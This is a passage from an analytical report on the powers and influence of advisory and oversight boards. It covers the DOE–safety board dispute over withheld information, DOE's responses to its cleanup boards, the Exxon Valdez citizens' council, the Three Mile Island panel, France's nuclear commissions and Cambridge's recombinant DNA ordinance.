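DOE set out its position in a 10 March memorandum to its local managers, which the safety board attached to its April letter. James McConnell of NNSA signed it with Greg Sosson, the cleanup official who had spoken to the local boards' chairs the year before. NNSA had already cut off the safety call and the Nevada reports in January, but the memorandum turned scattered refusals into a policy. Under the new policy, staff who thought a request might exceed the safety board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters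 and its lawyers.

McConnell and Sosson argued that the safety board is an advisory body and that its staff had at times exceeded their legal authority. They wrote that the board's remit covers defence nuclear facilities, but not the other buildings on the same sites or, in general, the safety of the weapons themselves. They also wrote that the board may review only standards already in force, and that DOE must protect the confidential deliberations of the President and the Secretary.

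The memorandum is partly right. The safety board accepts that it doesn't oversee the design of weapons, and a large site does contain buildings outside its remit. But the memorandum leaves out the sentence after the weapons exclusion in the law, which gives the safety board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The memorandum's argument about drafts is even weaker, because Congress amended the law to forbid the safety board from publishing confidential deliberations it receives, and that rule makes little sense unless the board is entitled to receive them.

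It is harder to say who should decide whether a particular building is a defence nuclear facility. If DOE decides alone, it can remove a building from review by reclassifying it, and the safety board can't check that decision without the information DOE has withheld. If the safety board decides alone, it sets the limits of its own remit. An outside referee would help, but the existing arrangement relies mostly on the two agencies agreeing.

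After the July report, the safety board stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports, its monthly site reports and other technical papers. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* quotes the board's explanation that it was working with DOE on how to review documents for sensitive content. The public had learned of the refusals in Nevada from one of these monthly reports, the April one. Community boards and neighbours therefore lost a source of independent information about the sites and of news about the dispute.

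The safety board also had little leverage over DOE. By law the Secretary must answer its formal recommendations, but he may reject them. Malone had reported in October 2025 that the board would lose the power to issue recommendations by January unless the administration filled some seats. The President had announced no nominees when Exchange Monitor wrote about the missing reports. Some DOE officials cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members the board has.

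In April the safety board wrote to the Secretary, giving him 30 days to explain how DOE would handle the requests. He had not replied by July, and a board spokesperson later said that DOE had not responded to the report to Congress either. DOE also gave no immediate comment to the trade press, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The March memorandum is therefore the fullest public statement of DOE's position.

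A legal right to information has to be enforced, in this case by Congress, which took until 2022 to settle the dispute that began in 2018. The right was still worth having because it obliged the safety board to report refusals every six months, so there is a public list of what DOE withheld and why. The community boards have no such right or list. A local manager can withhold a document from them without telling anyone, although a board is free to keep its own public log of what it asked for and what it received.

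### Classified and commercially secret material

Some of DOE's reasons for refusal would apply even if relations were good. Weapons designs have to stay secret, and a company may legitimately want to keep its methods from competitors. A board can deal with this in several ways, all of which make it somewhat less open.

A board can have members or staff with security clearances, or members who have signed confidentiality agreements if the secrets are commercial. They can then read the original documents, which is the best protection against a misleading briefing, but they can't explain everything they conclude. That is tolerable for an expert board, whose readers may trust its competence, but much harder for a community board, whose members are there partly to tell their neighbours what they have seen. Clearances also take time and exclude some people, and at a DOE site, the department under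 review grants them.

A board can publish most of a report and put the secret parts in a closed annex, a separate document for officials and cleared readers. This resembles the partly closed meetings that federal law already allows. An annex works well when the public part contains the recommendation and enough of the reasoning to judge it. But embarrassing material can end up in the annex along with the dangerous material, and the public can't tell which is which. The board can reduce this risk by publishing a list of what the annex covers and the legal ground for withholding each item.

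A board can also work from summaries that the sponsor has cleared for release. Every member can then see the same material and discuss it in public, but the members have to trust whoever wrote the summary. NNSA's slides from its safety call were a summary of sorts, and the safety board complained that they left out details of what people had said. It would help if one cleared person from outside the sponsor compared each summary with the original.

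Whichever method a board uses, someone has to check its reports for secrets before publication. If the sponsor checks them with no deadline, it can delay publication without ever refusing it. For commercial secrets, the board's founding agreement could set a limit, say 30 days, after which the board may publish unless the company has identified the passages it objects to. Classified material can't become public by default, so if a report may contain any, the most the board can safely publish after the deadline is a notice that the report exists and is waiting for clearance.

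## How advice is answered and whether it changes decisions

A board can have a clear remit, good members and the documents it needs, and still not change any decisions. Tracing a single recommendation from draft to decision helps show where the board loses influence.

### From a draft to a reply

The Department of Energy (DOE) answered Recommendation 260, the Oak Ridge board's list of requests about the site's new landfill, 47 days after the members approved it, about half the time that DOE's policy guide allows. By the spring of 2026 the board was working on advice about waste disposal capacity and organising site tours on the subject, according to slides on the local boards' activities (Department of Energy, 2026).

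DOE replied promptly, but the reply shows little sign that the board influenced its decisions. On the points that DOE said its plans already covered, the board either had no effect or had its effect years ago, through an earlier recommendation. The board's best chance of influence was the pipe for contaminated water, which DOE agreed to evaluate. If DOE builds the pipe, the board can fairly claim some credit. If DOE's engineers decide against it and explain why, they will at least have taken the request seriously. If DOE never reports back on the evaluation, the request will have failed even though DOE answered it on time.

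Advice can also be delayed before it reaches the sponsor. On 7 October 2021 the chairs and vice-chairs of the eight DOE boards passed a recommendation on improving the department's public outreach. All eight boards then approved it, and the EM Site-Specific Advisory Board (2022) sent it to William White, the head of the cleanup office, on 30 June 2022, almost nine months after the chairs' vote. That delay is probably acceptable for advice about outreach, but it would often be too long for advice about a contract or a cleanup plan.

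The sponsor may not reply to a board's advice. DOE faces no penalty for missing its 90-day target, and a board that hears nothing can only ask again. A public list of each recommendation, the date the board sent it and the status of the reply helps newcomers and reporters see what is overdue.

A sponsor can also meet the target without answering anything. A letter that thanks the members and promises to consider their views is quick to write, but the members can't tell from it whether anyone read all of their advice. In a useful reply, the sponsor accepts or rejects each request separately, explains any rejections, and names someone to carry out the rest by a certain date.

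A decision that the sponsor had already made is harder to spot, because the reply may be long, detailed and sincere. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) drew on interviews with officials and outside groups at four cleanup sites. Some groups at Hanford complained of a "decide-announce-defend" approach, in which DOE makes a decision, announces it, and then uses the consultation to defend it. One group had 90 days to comment on a document of nearly 5,000 pages. Other groups at Hanford said that relations had improved.

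Hanford officials also told GAO that they consider a topic timely if the cleanup work will begin within five years. This keeps discussion practical, but DOE may settle some of the largest questions in a decades-long cleanup much earlier than that. Board members who wait until a topic is timely may be able to advise only on the details.

Consulting people before a decision doesn't necessarily change it. At Moab, a former uranium mill in Utah, DOE wanted in 2021 to move some radiation monitoring stations that no longer produced useful data. Before deciding, officials showed the data to a local group, answered its questions and explained their reasons. GAO presented this as a decision informed by outside input, and consulting the group was good practice, but DOE did what it had wanted to do from the start. The main change was that the group became more willing to accept the move.

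### How DOE counts its boards' influence

The Department of Energy (DOE) itself tracks how many of its cleanup advisory boards' recommendations it implements. By September 2023 the local boards had made 1,782 recommendations, of which DOE had fully implemented 67 percent and partly implemented another 17 percent, according to its *With Over 2,000 Recommendations, EM Advisory Boards Are Integral to Cleanup* (2024). It had not implemented the remaining 285 or so. The Environmental Management Advisory Board, an expert board that advised the cleanup office on strategy, had made 237 recommendations, of which DOE had fully implemented 78 percent and partly implemented 18 percent.

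These rates are high for advice that DOE could have ignored, but they are hard to interpret. DOE itself judged which recommendations it had implemented, and its article doesn't define "implemented." DOE may have counted advice to do something it already planned the same as advice that changed an official's mind, and a request for a clearer newsletter the same as a request for another treatment plant. Boards may also learn over the years what DOE will agree to and stop asking for anything else, so a combined rate of 84 percent could come from either an influential board or a cautious one.

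The boards' own reports don't establish whether their advice changes decisions. The Idaho board's slides for spring 2026 list DOE's accomplishments, such as demolishing a prototype naval reactor and sending the 7,500th shipment of transuranic waste to the underground repository in New Mexico. Members may have pushed for some of this work, but the slides don't connect any of it to a recommendation. The Nevada board made a smaller and more useful claim, that its recommendations had improved the cleanup office's contribution to the site's annual environmental report. Readers could check this by comparing reports from before and after the recommendations.

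A good implementation rate also does little to protect a board. Exchange Monitor's *Administration not renewing nuclear cleanup advisory board* reported that DOE later let the expert board's charter expire while thanking its members for their advice.

An outside evaluation could test DOE's figures. In 2024 GAO recommended that the department carry out and document an "objective evaluation" of how the local boards operate and how effective they are. Exchange Monitor's *Environmental Management to evaluate effectiveness of citizen advisory boards by early 2026* (2024) reports that DOE agreed and promised to do it by January 2026. However, GAO specifically asked DOE to examine problems with recruitment, appointments, representation, attendance and turnover. DOE could report on all of these without examining whether a board had ever changed one of its decisions. A better test would have someone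 outside the department compare DOE's plans before and after each of a sample of, say, fifty recommendations.

### Satisfied members, good advice and changed decisions

Researchers have studied boards like these for decades, but they have measured different things: whether members felt the sponsor treated them well, whether their advice was sound, and whether it changed the sponsor's decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a manager can keep members happy without changing any plans, or adopt advice from members who have resigned in disgust.

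The most detailed work on DOE's boards concerns how people experienced them. In *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs*, Bradbury, Branch and Malone (2003) studied seven sites between January and June 2002 by watching meetings, reading documents and interviewing people with different views of the cleanup. They wanted to know whether taking part had helped people get their issues onto DOE's agenda, influence its decisions, build respectful relationships with officials and hold the department to its commitments.

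Interviewees thought well of the boards, whose members had time to understand a site as a whole and remembered old commitments after DOE staff had moved on. But many doubted that officials at DOE headquarters still cared what the boards thought. Headquarters had not consulted the boards beforehand on a major review of the cleanup programme, plans to speed up the work, or budget priorities. A board could therefore work well with local officials while headquarters made the most important decisions without it.

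Bradbury and colleagues worked for a laboratory that the research organisation Battelle runs for DOE, and DOE staff reviewed their report before it came out. This makes the report's criticism of headquarters more convincing than its praise for the boards. The evidence on whether the boards changed decisions is also indirect, since people who say they influenced a plan may be wrong, and officials have reasons to agree with them.

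Members' satisfaction is useful information for a sponsor. In 2026 the board at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio, publicly commended DOE for keeping its promises, including one to report regularly on environmental data. A few years earlier, groups near the site were angry that DOE had taken more than 18 months to tell them about radioactive contamination detected at a middle school in 2017. DOE later hired a local expert as site manager, and several groups told GAO that DOE had become more open. The board's praise may well reflect a real improvement in how DOE shares information, but not necessarily in what it decides.

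### What 239 cases can show

The largest set of comparisons comes from Beierle and Cayford's *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001). They screened more than 1,800 published accounts of public involvement in American environmental decisions and kept 239. Researchers coded each account on more than 100 points, usually as low, medium or high. They also rated the evidence for each score and discarded scores that were little more than guesses. To check consistency, pairs of researchers coded about a tenth of the cases separately and had to agree on at least two-thirds of the codes, which is an accepted but not very demanding standard for this method.

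The table gives the results for the five goals that Beierle and Cayford used to define success. Few cases had enough evidence for every goal. The researchers could score 195 cases on public values, for example, but only 86 on trust.

| Goal | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Resolving conflict | 61% | 18% | 21% |
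| Bringing public values into the decision | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Building trust in the agency | 45% | 14% | 41% |

Participants learned a lot and often contributed something useful, but they came to trust the agency in fewer than half of the cases. Of the five scores, the one for public values comes closest to measuring influence, but a high score doesn't prove that the public changed the decision, because the coders couldn't see what the agency would have decided otherwise. The cases also range from public hearings to formal negotiations, so the percentages don't describe advisory boards in particular.

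About half of the cases involved groups that tried to reach consensus, including some advisory committees on DOE cleanup. A larger share of these cases than of the others scored high on every goal, but the groups consulted the wider public less. In 36 percent of the 73 consensus cases that resolved a conflict, the agreement was dubious because it was easier to reach with certain groups absent, dissenters gone or an issue avoided. A sponsor who keeps a divisive question outside a board's remit may get agreement for the same reason.

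Agreement of this kind can break down once officials act on it. Beierle and Cayford describe an 11-person task force that New York's conservation agency chose to advise on controlling deer near Rochester. The members reached consensus with little outside input, and the agency adopted their recommendations, a success by the usual measures of influence. But protesters turned up at the press conference, opponents went to court and delayed the plan, and someone left fake pipe bombs on the property of two households that supported it.

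### Published cases and forgotten ones

All of these percentages depend on which cases somebody wrote about. To enter Beierle and Cayford's data, a case first had to interest an academic, an official or a student, who then had to record enough about what happened and how it turned out. A board that met for two years, received some polite letters and stopped meeting is unlikely to have attracted that interest.

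Beierle and Cayford checked for this bias and found some tilt towards successful cases, but concluded that it did not change their main findings. Comparisons between consensus groups and other formats should still hold if the tilt affects both about equally, but the percentages themselves are probably too high for public participation in general.

The same problem is worse in studies of a single board. Sager and Zakaras (2014) read the Hanford board's formal advice, interviewed its members and officials, and judged the board a promising way to make DOE answerable to local people. They may be right about Hanford, but its board is unusually well known, so we can't infer much from it about lesser-known boards elsewhere.

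Reviewers of the literature are more cautious about influence. In *Citizen Advisory Committees and Environmental Policy*, Lynn and Busenberg (1995) examined 14 empirical studies published between 1976 and 1994, a mixture of case studies, large surveys and consultants' reports. For each study they noted, among other things, the method, the organisation that received the advice and how the researchers defined success. They found that the committees' influence on policy varied from case to case, which is probably the safest result to apply to a new board. Averaging the studies would be misleading because one researcher might measure success by committee members' satisfaction and another by whether policy changed.

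Chess and Purcell (1999), in *Public participation and the environment*, reviewed studies of public meetings, workshops and advisory committees and concluded that the format does not determine success. The sponsor's conduct probably accounts for some of the variation in success. Branch and Bradbury (2006), in *Comparison of DOE and Army Advisory Boards*, compared the policies and management behind DOE's boards and seven Army boards, as well as how the boards performed.

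In a broad 2008 review, the US National Academies took a more favourable view. They concluded that public participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can increase trust when an agency does it well, but can have the opposite effects when the agency does it badly. This conclusion is rather hard to disprove, since anyone can blame a failure afterwards on how the agency handled it.

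The review's practical advice is easier to test, because an outsider can check it before the results are in. An agency should state at the outset how it will use the public's input and commit enough staff and money. Outside experts whom all parties trust should review the official analysis, and everyone should be able to reopen old conclusions when new information arrives, according to *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008). DOE's local boards, which have no independent experts of their own, get only part of this.

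### Tanker escorts in Prince William Sound

An Alaskan council shows what a board can do with more support. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil, as Devens (2000) recounts in *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil*. The oil affected more than 1,500 miles of shoreline. After the spill, local people and the oil industry set up the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). Devens was its executive director when the paper was written. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 recognises the council, and the industry funds it under a contract. Like the Oak Ridge board, the council is advisory, and it can't give orders to a tanker captain or an oil company.

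One of the main disputes after the spill was about the escort tugs that the oil companies had introduced to accompany loaded tankers out of the sound. If a tanker's engines or steering failed, the tugs would attach lines and hold it off the rocks (Merrick et al., 2002, *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment*). The 1990 act required two escorts for each loaded tanker, and the companies sometimes used three, depending on the wind and the size of the ship. The parties disagreed about how much safer the existing measures had made the sound and what further measures would achieve.

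Volunteer boards usually do badly in technical disputes with an operator. The operator's engineers produce a study concluding that the existing equipment is good enough. If the board can afford its own engineer, that engineer concludes the opposite. Each side then attacks the other's assumptions, and officials can choose whichever study suits them.

In Prince William Sound the parties agreed on a joint study instead. They formed a steering committee drawn from the oil industry, government, local industry and local citizens, which hired a single team of consultants. The team built a detailed model of the sound that combined simulation, data analysis and expert judgment, according to *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment*. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Records can show how often ships break down, but serious accidents are too rare for records alone to show their causes.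 Simulation lets analysts test many combinations of traffic and weather, and experts can estimate what the other two methods cannot supply.

The committee gave citizens a say much earlier than an ordinary advisory board would have. DOE's boards normally hear about a technical study when officials present it. Members of a steering committee can argue about who should do the work, which accidents to include and which remedies to test before the results are known. Because the companies and the citizens had both agreed to the method, either would also find it awkward to reject a result they disliked. This arrangement is close to the independent review that the National Academies later recommended, except that the outside experts did the analysis themselves.

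A joint study can narrow an argument about how likely an accident is, but it can't settle how much risk to accept or make a company pay for a better tug. In Prince William Sound, the council (PWSRCAC), the tanker operators, the Coast Guard and Alaska's environment department all took part in the collaborative work that guided the design of the escort system. But according to a later PWSRCAC report, the department's legal authority as a regulator "compelled" the system that the companies finally adopted. The council had every reason to claim the credit for itself, so its account is fairly reliable on this point.

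The council therefore influenced the final system, but it was not the only influence, and we cannot know how much of that system the state would have required without it. The case also suggests that boards can benefit from sending regulators copies of their advice. If DOE rejects a request in Recommendation 260 that falls within the regulators' powers, the regulators who received copies can still pursue it. If a board's sponsor answers to no such regulator, the board has to persuade the sponsor itself.

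## When pressure widens the remit or puts the board into law

Unlike the cleanup boards of the US Department of Energy (DOE), the Prince William Sound council is recognised in an act of Congress. Boards seldom start with such standing, but some acquire it later through formalisation, in which a sponsor or a legislature gives them a firmer legal basis or wider written powers. A panel at Three Mile Island gained a new subject this way, France's nuclear commissions gained legal rights, and the advice of a temporary board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, became a city law.

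### Health effects at Three Mile Island

After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to oversee a long cleanup, and local residents had little reason to trust it. In October 1980 it appointed a panel of twelve led by John Minnich of the local county commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) told the members in their letter of appointment that it wanted "a broad representation of views", but that the NRC and its staff would still make the decisions about the cleanup. In the same letter, it gave a technical role to an existing NRC expert board.

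In one sentence, a draft charter from the NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, limited the panel to advising on the major activities needed to decontaminate the plant and clean it up safely. The charter that Kammerer (1982) sent to Congress on the NRC's behalf two years later kept the same wording. It allowed $10,000 for members' expenses, and the panel was expected to meet four times a year.

Residents also wanted to discuss whether the accident had harmed their health. An official could reasonably treat this as a separate subject, since the releases of 1979 were over and the cleanup dealt with what remained in the building. But people who feared the plant had already made them ill were unlikely to see why they should discuss only the next stage of the cleanup.

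In March 1985 the panel met the NRC's commissioners, who afterwards asked their staff to summarize the health studies and advise whether anyone should do more. The staff's reply in May, *Staff Actions from the March 7, 1985 Commissioners' Meeting* (Dircks, 1985), described about ten studies, mostly by Pennsylvania's health department. One was a census of the 35,930 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, so that researchers could follow their health for twenty years or more. Another compared roughly 4,000 pregnancies around the time of the accident with a similar number a year later, and found no significant difference in deaths, birth defects or premature births.

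According to the same paper, the highest dose anyone outside the plant could have received was 175 millirem, about half of what an American receives from natural sources in a year. The average likely dose within five miles was 9 millirem. The clearest harm was psychological. Mothers of small children near the plant had more anxiety and depression in the following year than similar mothers near another nuclear site. The staff concluded that no studies were needed beyond those already planned.

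This was a serious body of work, but it was unlikely to persuade people who distrusted the official figures. The staff had included only studies that scientists generally accepted, and they expected no physical harm partly because the officially reported releases were small. Residents who thought the releases had been larger would have wanted someone else to check those figures first.

At a meeting in Washington on 20 June 1985, the NRC's commissioners invited the panel's views on the staff paper before making a decision. The panel members replied that it would not be appropriate for them to comment. On 2 August the NRC's chairman, Palladino (1985), wrote to the panel's new chairman, Arthur Morris, the mayor of Lancaster, to say that the NRC had accepted the staff's conclusion.

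Palladino's letter doesn't give the members' reason for declining. They may have thought that the charter forbade it, or that twelve local people could not judge a stack of epidemiological studies. Either way, the panel had no mandate to accept a sponsor's offer of a chance to influence a decision that the members' neighbours cared about.

In 1986, at the panel's request, the NRC added health issues to the charter. The later Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Charter for Advisory Panel for the Decontamination of Three Mile Island* (1990) shows how carefully it did so. The panel could now also advise on the public's reactions to plans for health studies and to their results. The studies could come from federal or state agencies or from the Three Mile Island Public Health Fund, which was paying for a cancer study by researchers at Columbia University. Three attached criteria then limited the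 new subject:

- The meetings were a way to pass on the plans and results of studies of the accident. Presentations on broader government research into low-level radiation were allowed if they might help the public.
- The panel would not act as a referee or an independent technical reviewer of the studies, or of general questions such as radiation standards.
- The cleanup would remain the priority, and health would not dominate the agenda.

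The panel could therefore hear about a study and tell the NRC that residents did not believe it, but it could not say whether the residents were right. A fair argument for this limit is that most members had no training in epidemiology, and a lay verdict on a cancer study could mislead people. The NRC could have addressed this concern by paying an independent epidemiologist to advise the panel, although the expense allowance, which the 1990 charter raised to $15,000, would not have covered much of that work.

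The NRC decided against further studies in August 1985, before health was added to the panel's charter. That was the main decision on health that the panel might have influenced, so widening the remit afterward required some meeting time from the NRC and probably not much else.

### Thirteen years of meetings

The NRC paid for a study of the panel, *Lessons learned from the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Advisory Panel* (1994). Researchers from Battelle, which also employed the people who later evaluated DOE's boards, used meeting transcripts and interviews with past and present participants. They counted 78 meetings in thirteen years, or about six a year instead of the four planned in the charter. The panel held public meetings near the plant and also met regularly with the NRC's commissioners in Washington. The researchers interviewed only participants, and neighbours who had given up on the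 panel might have described it differently.

Letting residents raise their health at these meetings made practical sense, because frightened people soon get angry if the chairman keeps ruling their questions out of order. It would be hard to show that the wider agenda made later meetings calmer, though, because some of the anger would have faded with time anyway.

Public attention had faded by 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Mile Island, 9 Years Later* reported that most people without property near the plant seemed to have lost interest in the reactor. Joel Roth, a panel member, recalled a "full media blitz" at the early meetings and said that only some local people still came.

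Regular public meetings help both residents and the regulator up to a point, because residents can raise concerns without organising a protest. But protest is also how residents get a regulator to change its mind. The NRC had kept every decision about the cleanup for itself and its staff, so a panel that calmed residents without changing those decisions would have helped the NRC more than it helped them.

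### France's commissions before the law

The French commissions had a wider remit from the start, but for a quarter of a century they lacked the legal powers to match. The first began at Fessenheim in 1977. A Socialist-led government took office in spring 1981, and that year its prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, told the prefects, who represent the state in each département, to help set up similar bodies elsewhere.

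Mauroy gave his instructions in the French government's *Commission d'information auprès des grands équipements énergétiques* (1981), a circular dated 15 December. It followed a National Assembly debate on energy policy in which members had called for local authorities to share responsibility with the state. The circular covered nuclear and conventional power stations above 1,000 megawatts, plants that reprocess spent fuel, large dams and underground gas stores. Mauroy added that he particularly wanted commissions set up soon at every civil nuclear site.

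The elected council of the département had to take the initiative. It also had to find most of the money, because local authorities that profited from a plant were supposed to pay for its commission once the plant was running. The state might contribute while a plant was being built. Until the state had a budget for this, the company building the plant would pay the council 100,000 francs a year (less than $20,000 at the time) for a large power station and half that for other facilities.

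The circular was generous in two ways by the standards of the American boards. Mauroy thought a commission especially desirable while a site was still under study, so that local people could follow the choice of site before anyone decided to build. DOE's boards were set up at sites where the damage was decades old. The commissions could also obtain all of the operator's information and studies, and regulators' instructions to it, except for commercial secrets and matters of defence or protection against sabotage. The government promised to use those exceptions only where strictly necessary.

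A commission's chair could send opinions and recommendations to the energy minister, who had no duty to reply. A yearly conference of the chairs could do the same, and the government said it would consult the conference on reforms to the procedures for large energy projects.

The commissions were legally weak because a circular instructs officials but gives a citizens' body no right that a court will enforce against a company. If an operator withheld a report, the commission could complain to the prefect but could not force its release. Much therefore depended on the local operator, the local council and the energy of the chair, which helps explain why only some commissions did much more than pass on official information.

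The commissions' membership may have mattered more in the long run than their powers. Elected politicians were to hold at least half the seats, and Mauroy considered it essential to include the member of parliament, mayors and département councillors most affected by a plant. Some members who experienced the commissions' frustrations were therefore in a position to change the law, or knew someone who was.

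### What the 2006 law added

The change came with the law of 13 June 2006 on transparency and safety in nuclear matters, which required a local information commission at every site with a major nuclear installation. By then, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had badly damaged French confidence in official assurances about radioactivity. A decree of 12 March 2008 set out the details, including the membership. Elected politicians kept at least half the seats, and environmental groups, trade unions, and a mixed group of experts and business people each got at least a tenth.

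| | Circular of 1981 | Law of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a commission exists | The département council decides | Compulsory at every major nuclear site |
| Subjects | Public information and the plant's impact | Nuclear safety, radiation protection and effects on people and the environment |
| Information | Access to the operator's studies, as a matter of government policy | The operator and the state must supply the documents it needs, apart from protected secrets |
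| Expert studies | Not mentioned | It may commission them, including studies of local health, and have releases measured |
| Consultation | It may send opinions to the minister | The authorities must consult it on projects that go to a public inquiry |
| Money | Mainly local authorities, with interim payments from companies | The state and local authorities, with a possible share of a nuclear tax |

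The right to commission studies is the largest gain. The Three Mile Island panel could listen to a health study but not review it, while a French commission can order its own. It can also have someone independent sample a river downstream of a plant and compare the results with the operator's. Even if a commission rarely does this, the possibility gives the operator a reason to be careful with its own figures.

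The right to documents is also stronger than anything DOE's local boards have, because a commission can rely on a statute when an operator refuses. It would still have to be willing to sue a company that may be the largest employer in the area, and half its members are politicians who have to be re-elected there. The commissions also remain advisory. The nuclear safety authority must consult them on certain projects but can approve a project they oppose.

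### The missing share of the tax

Independent studies cost money, and the French law of 2006 let commissions receive part of the tax that nuclear operators pay on each of their installations. The tax brings in several hundred million euros a year, so even one percent would have come to several million. More than a decade later, the commissions had received none of it.

The reason is that the promise came with two conditions. A commission could receive tax money only if it was a separate legal entity, such as a registered association, and most were still part of the département's administration. More importantly, the share had to be set in a finance act, the state's annual budget law. Parliament could therefore vote for the principle in 2006 without giving up revenue, and each later government could keep the whole tax by leaving the share out of its budget. The safety authority asked governments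 to put the arrangement into effect, without success.

The commissions relied instead on support from local councils and on grants from the safety authority, which came to roughly a million euros a year for some thirty-five commissions and their national association. That pays for a few part-time staff, meetings, a newsletter and an occasional study. The commissions therefore depend on a yearly decision by one of the bodies whose work they follow. In January 2025 the safety authority merged with the state's institute for radiation research to form a new authority, so the commissions' main national funder now also employs many of the country's official radiation experts. A commission that wants a second opinion on those experts' work now has more reason to want money from another source.

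A fixed percentage of the tax would have been harder to cut as a punishment than a grant that officials review every year. It would not have made the commissions fully independent, because parliament could still have cut it. The safest option was to write the percentage into the 2006 law.

### A narrow question in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Cambridge moved much faster. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered microbe could escape and make people ill, while others thought the risk very small. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, had just issued guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4 (the strictest). Harvard's laboratory was to be a P3.

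A local weekly newspaper took up the story, and the city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing crowds. At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of politically radical scientists. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). It also voted to create an Experimentation Review Board.

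The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members, and he explained his reasoning frankly in a letter to the council dated 6 August 1976. Some people had advised him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but he rejected that because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals (Sullivan, 1976). Others wanted a board of scientists. He rejected that too, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted that he could find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds.

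He chose nine residents instead. They included a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a specialist in infectious diseases, a university researcher in urban and environmental policy, and two former city councillors. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. But several worked in health care, and at least two knew how to get a measure through the council, so they were hardly a random sample of the city.

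Sullivan asked the board to consider only whether recombinant DNA research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. He did not ask whether the research was worthwhile, whether it was ethical to alter living things, or who would profit from it, although people had raised larger questions in public.

The board's powers were wide for such a small task. It could obtain plans for P3 laboratories and reports from the biological safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With the city manager's approval, it could hire its own scientific consultants. Sullivan also asked the universities to let the city's health commissioner attend their safety committees and see the minutes. Oddly, the commissioner, Francis Comunale, was both the board's first chairman and the official it was supposed to advise.

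The members worked rather like a jury and heard arguments from each side. On 21 December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with more precautions than the NIH required. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quoted praise from Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and from George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it. Wald said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had shown sober judgment. Praise from an expert who disagrees with the result is better evidence of a fair process than the members' own satisfaction.

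### From the board's report to a city law

On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to pass an ordinance based on the report. According to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, it first rejected a separate proposal from Alfred Vellucci, the mayor and the best-known critic of the research, who then voted for the ordinance. The council had split 5–4 in July on the different question of a temporary ban, but seven months later it agreed unanimously on permanent rules.

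The board's influence is easier to trace here than in almost any case involving DOE's boards, because the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) refers to its report by section and article and writes the recommendations into law. The NIH guidelines had applied to research with NIH money. The ordinance applied them to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, and added the board's extra conditions:

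- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff and submit the manual to the city.
- Its own safety committee had to include laboratory technicians and at least one outsider, whom the city's Health Policy Board would approve.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened microbes that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- Researchers had to check that their microbes were pure and test whether common antibiotics still worked against the altered ones.
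- Institutions had to try to monitor whether the microbes were surviving in their workers, for example in the gut, and to report any unusual illness to the city.

The ordinance banned anything more dangerous than this combination of P3 laboratory and weakened microbe. An institution that broke the rules could be fined $200 a day, a trivial sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also impose the more serious penalty of closing the building.

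Several of these conditions went beyond the question Sullivan had asked. He wanted to know whether P3 research might harm public health, and the members proposed a scheme for supervising recombinant DNA work in general. Nobody seems to have objected that they had exceeded their remit. The narrow question had helped them reach an answer in about four months, and the council, which wanted a way out of its dispute, could use as much of the answer as it liked.

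The ordinance also created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee, made up of the health commissioner, the head of the Health Policy Board and at least three members appointed by the city manager. It would review every proposal for recombinant DNA research, visit laboratories and receive reports of violations. It also had one power beyond giving advice. If the NIH lowered the containment level for a type of experiment below that in its 1976 guidelines, researchers in Cambridge needed the committee's approval before they could do the experiment.

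The committee was still working out how much to take on in December 1977, when three members of the original board urged it to review the research broadly (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). When companies later wanted to use recombinant DNA for manufacturing, the council asked the lay board, which had been dormant since 1977, to study calls for strict rules on commercial production. McKibben (1980) reported the vote that November in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The council had widened the board's remit from one kind of laboratory to an industry without waiting for an accident.

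The permanent committee survives as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), its membership follows much the same formula as in 1977. When the federal definition of recombinant DNA changes, the commissioner has sixty days to act. If the commissioner does nothing, the change takes effect in the city. The rules can therefore keep up with the science even when officials are busy, but a change that deserved attention could also take effect without review.

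The city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, which counts against the fear that a lay board with a say over research would drive it away. This doesn't prove that the ordinance was good for business, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

### What the three cases share

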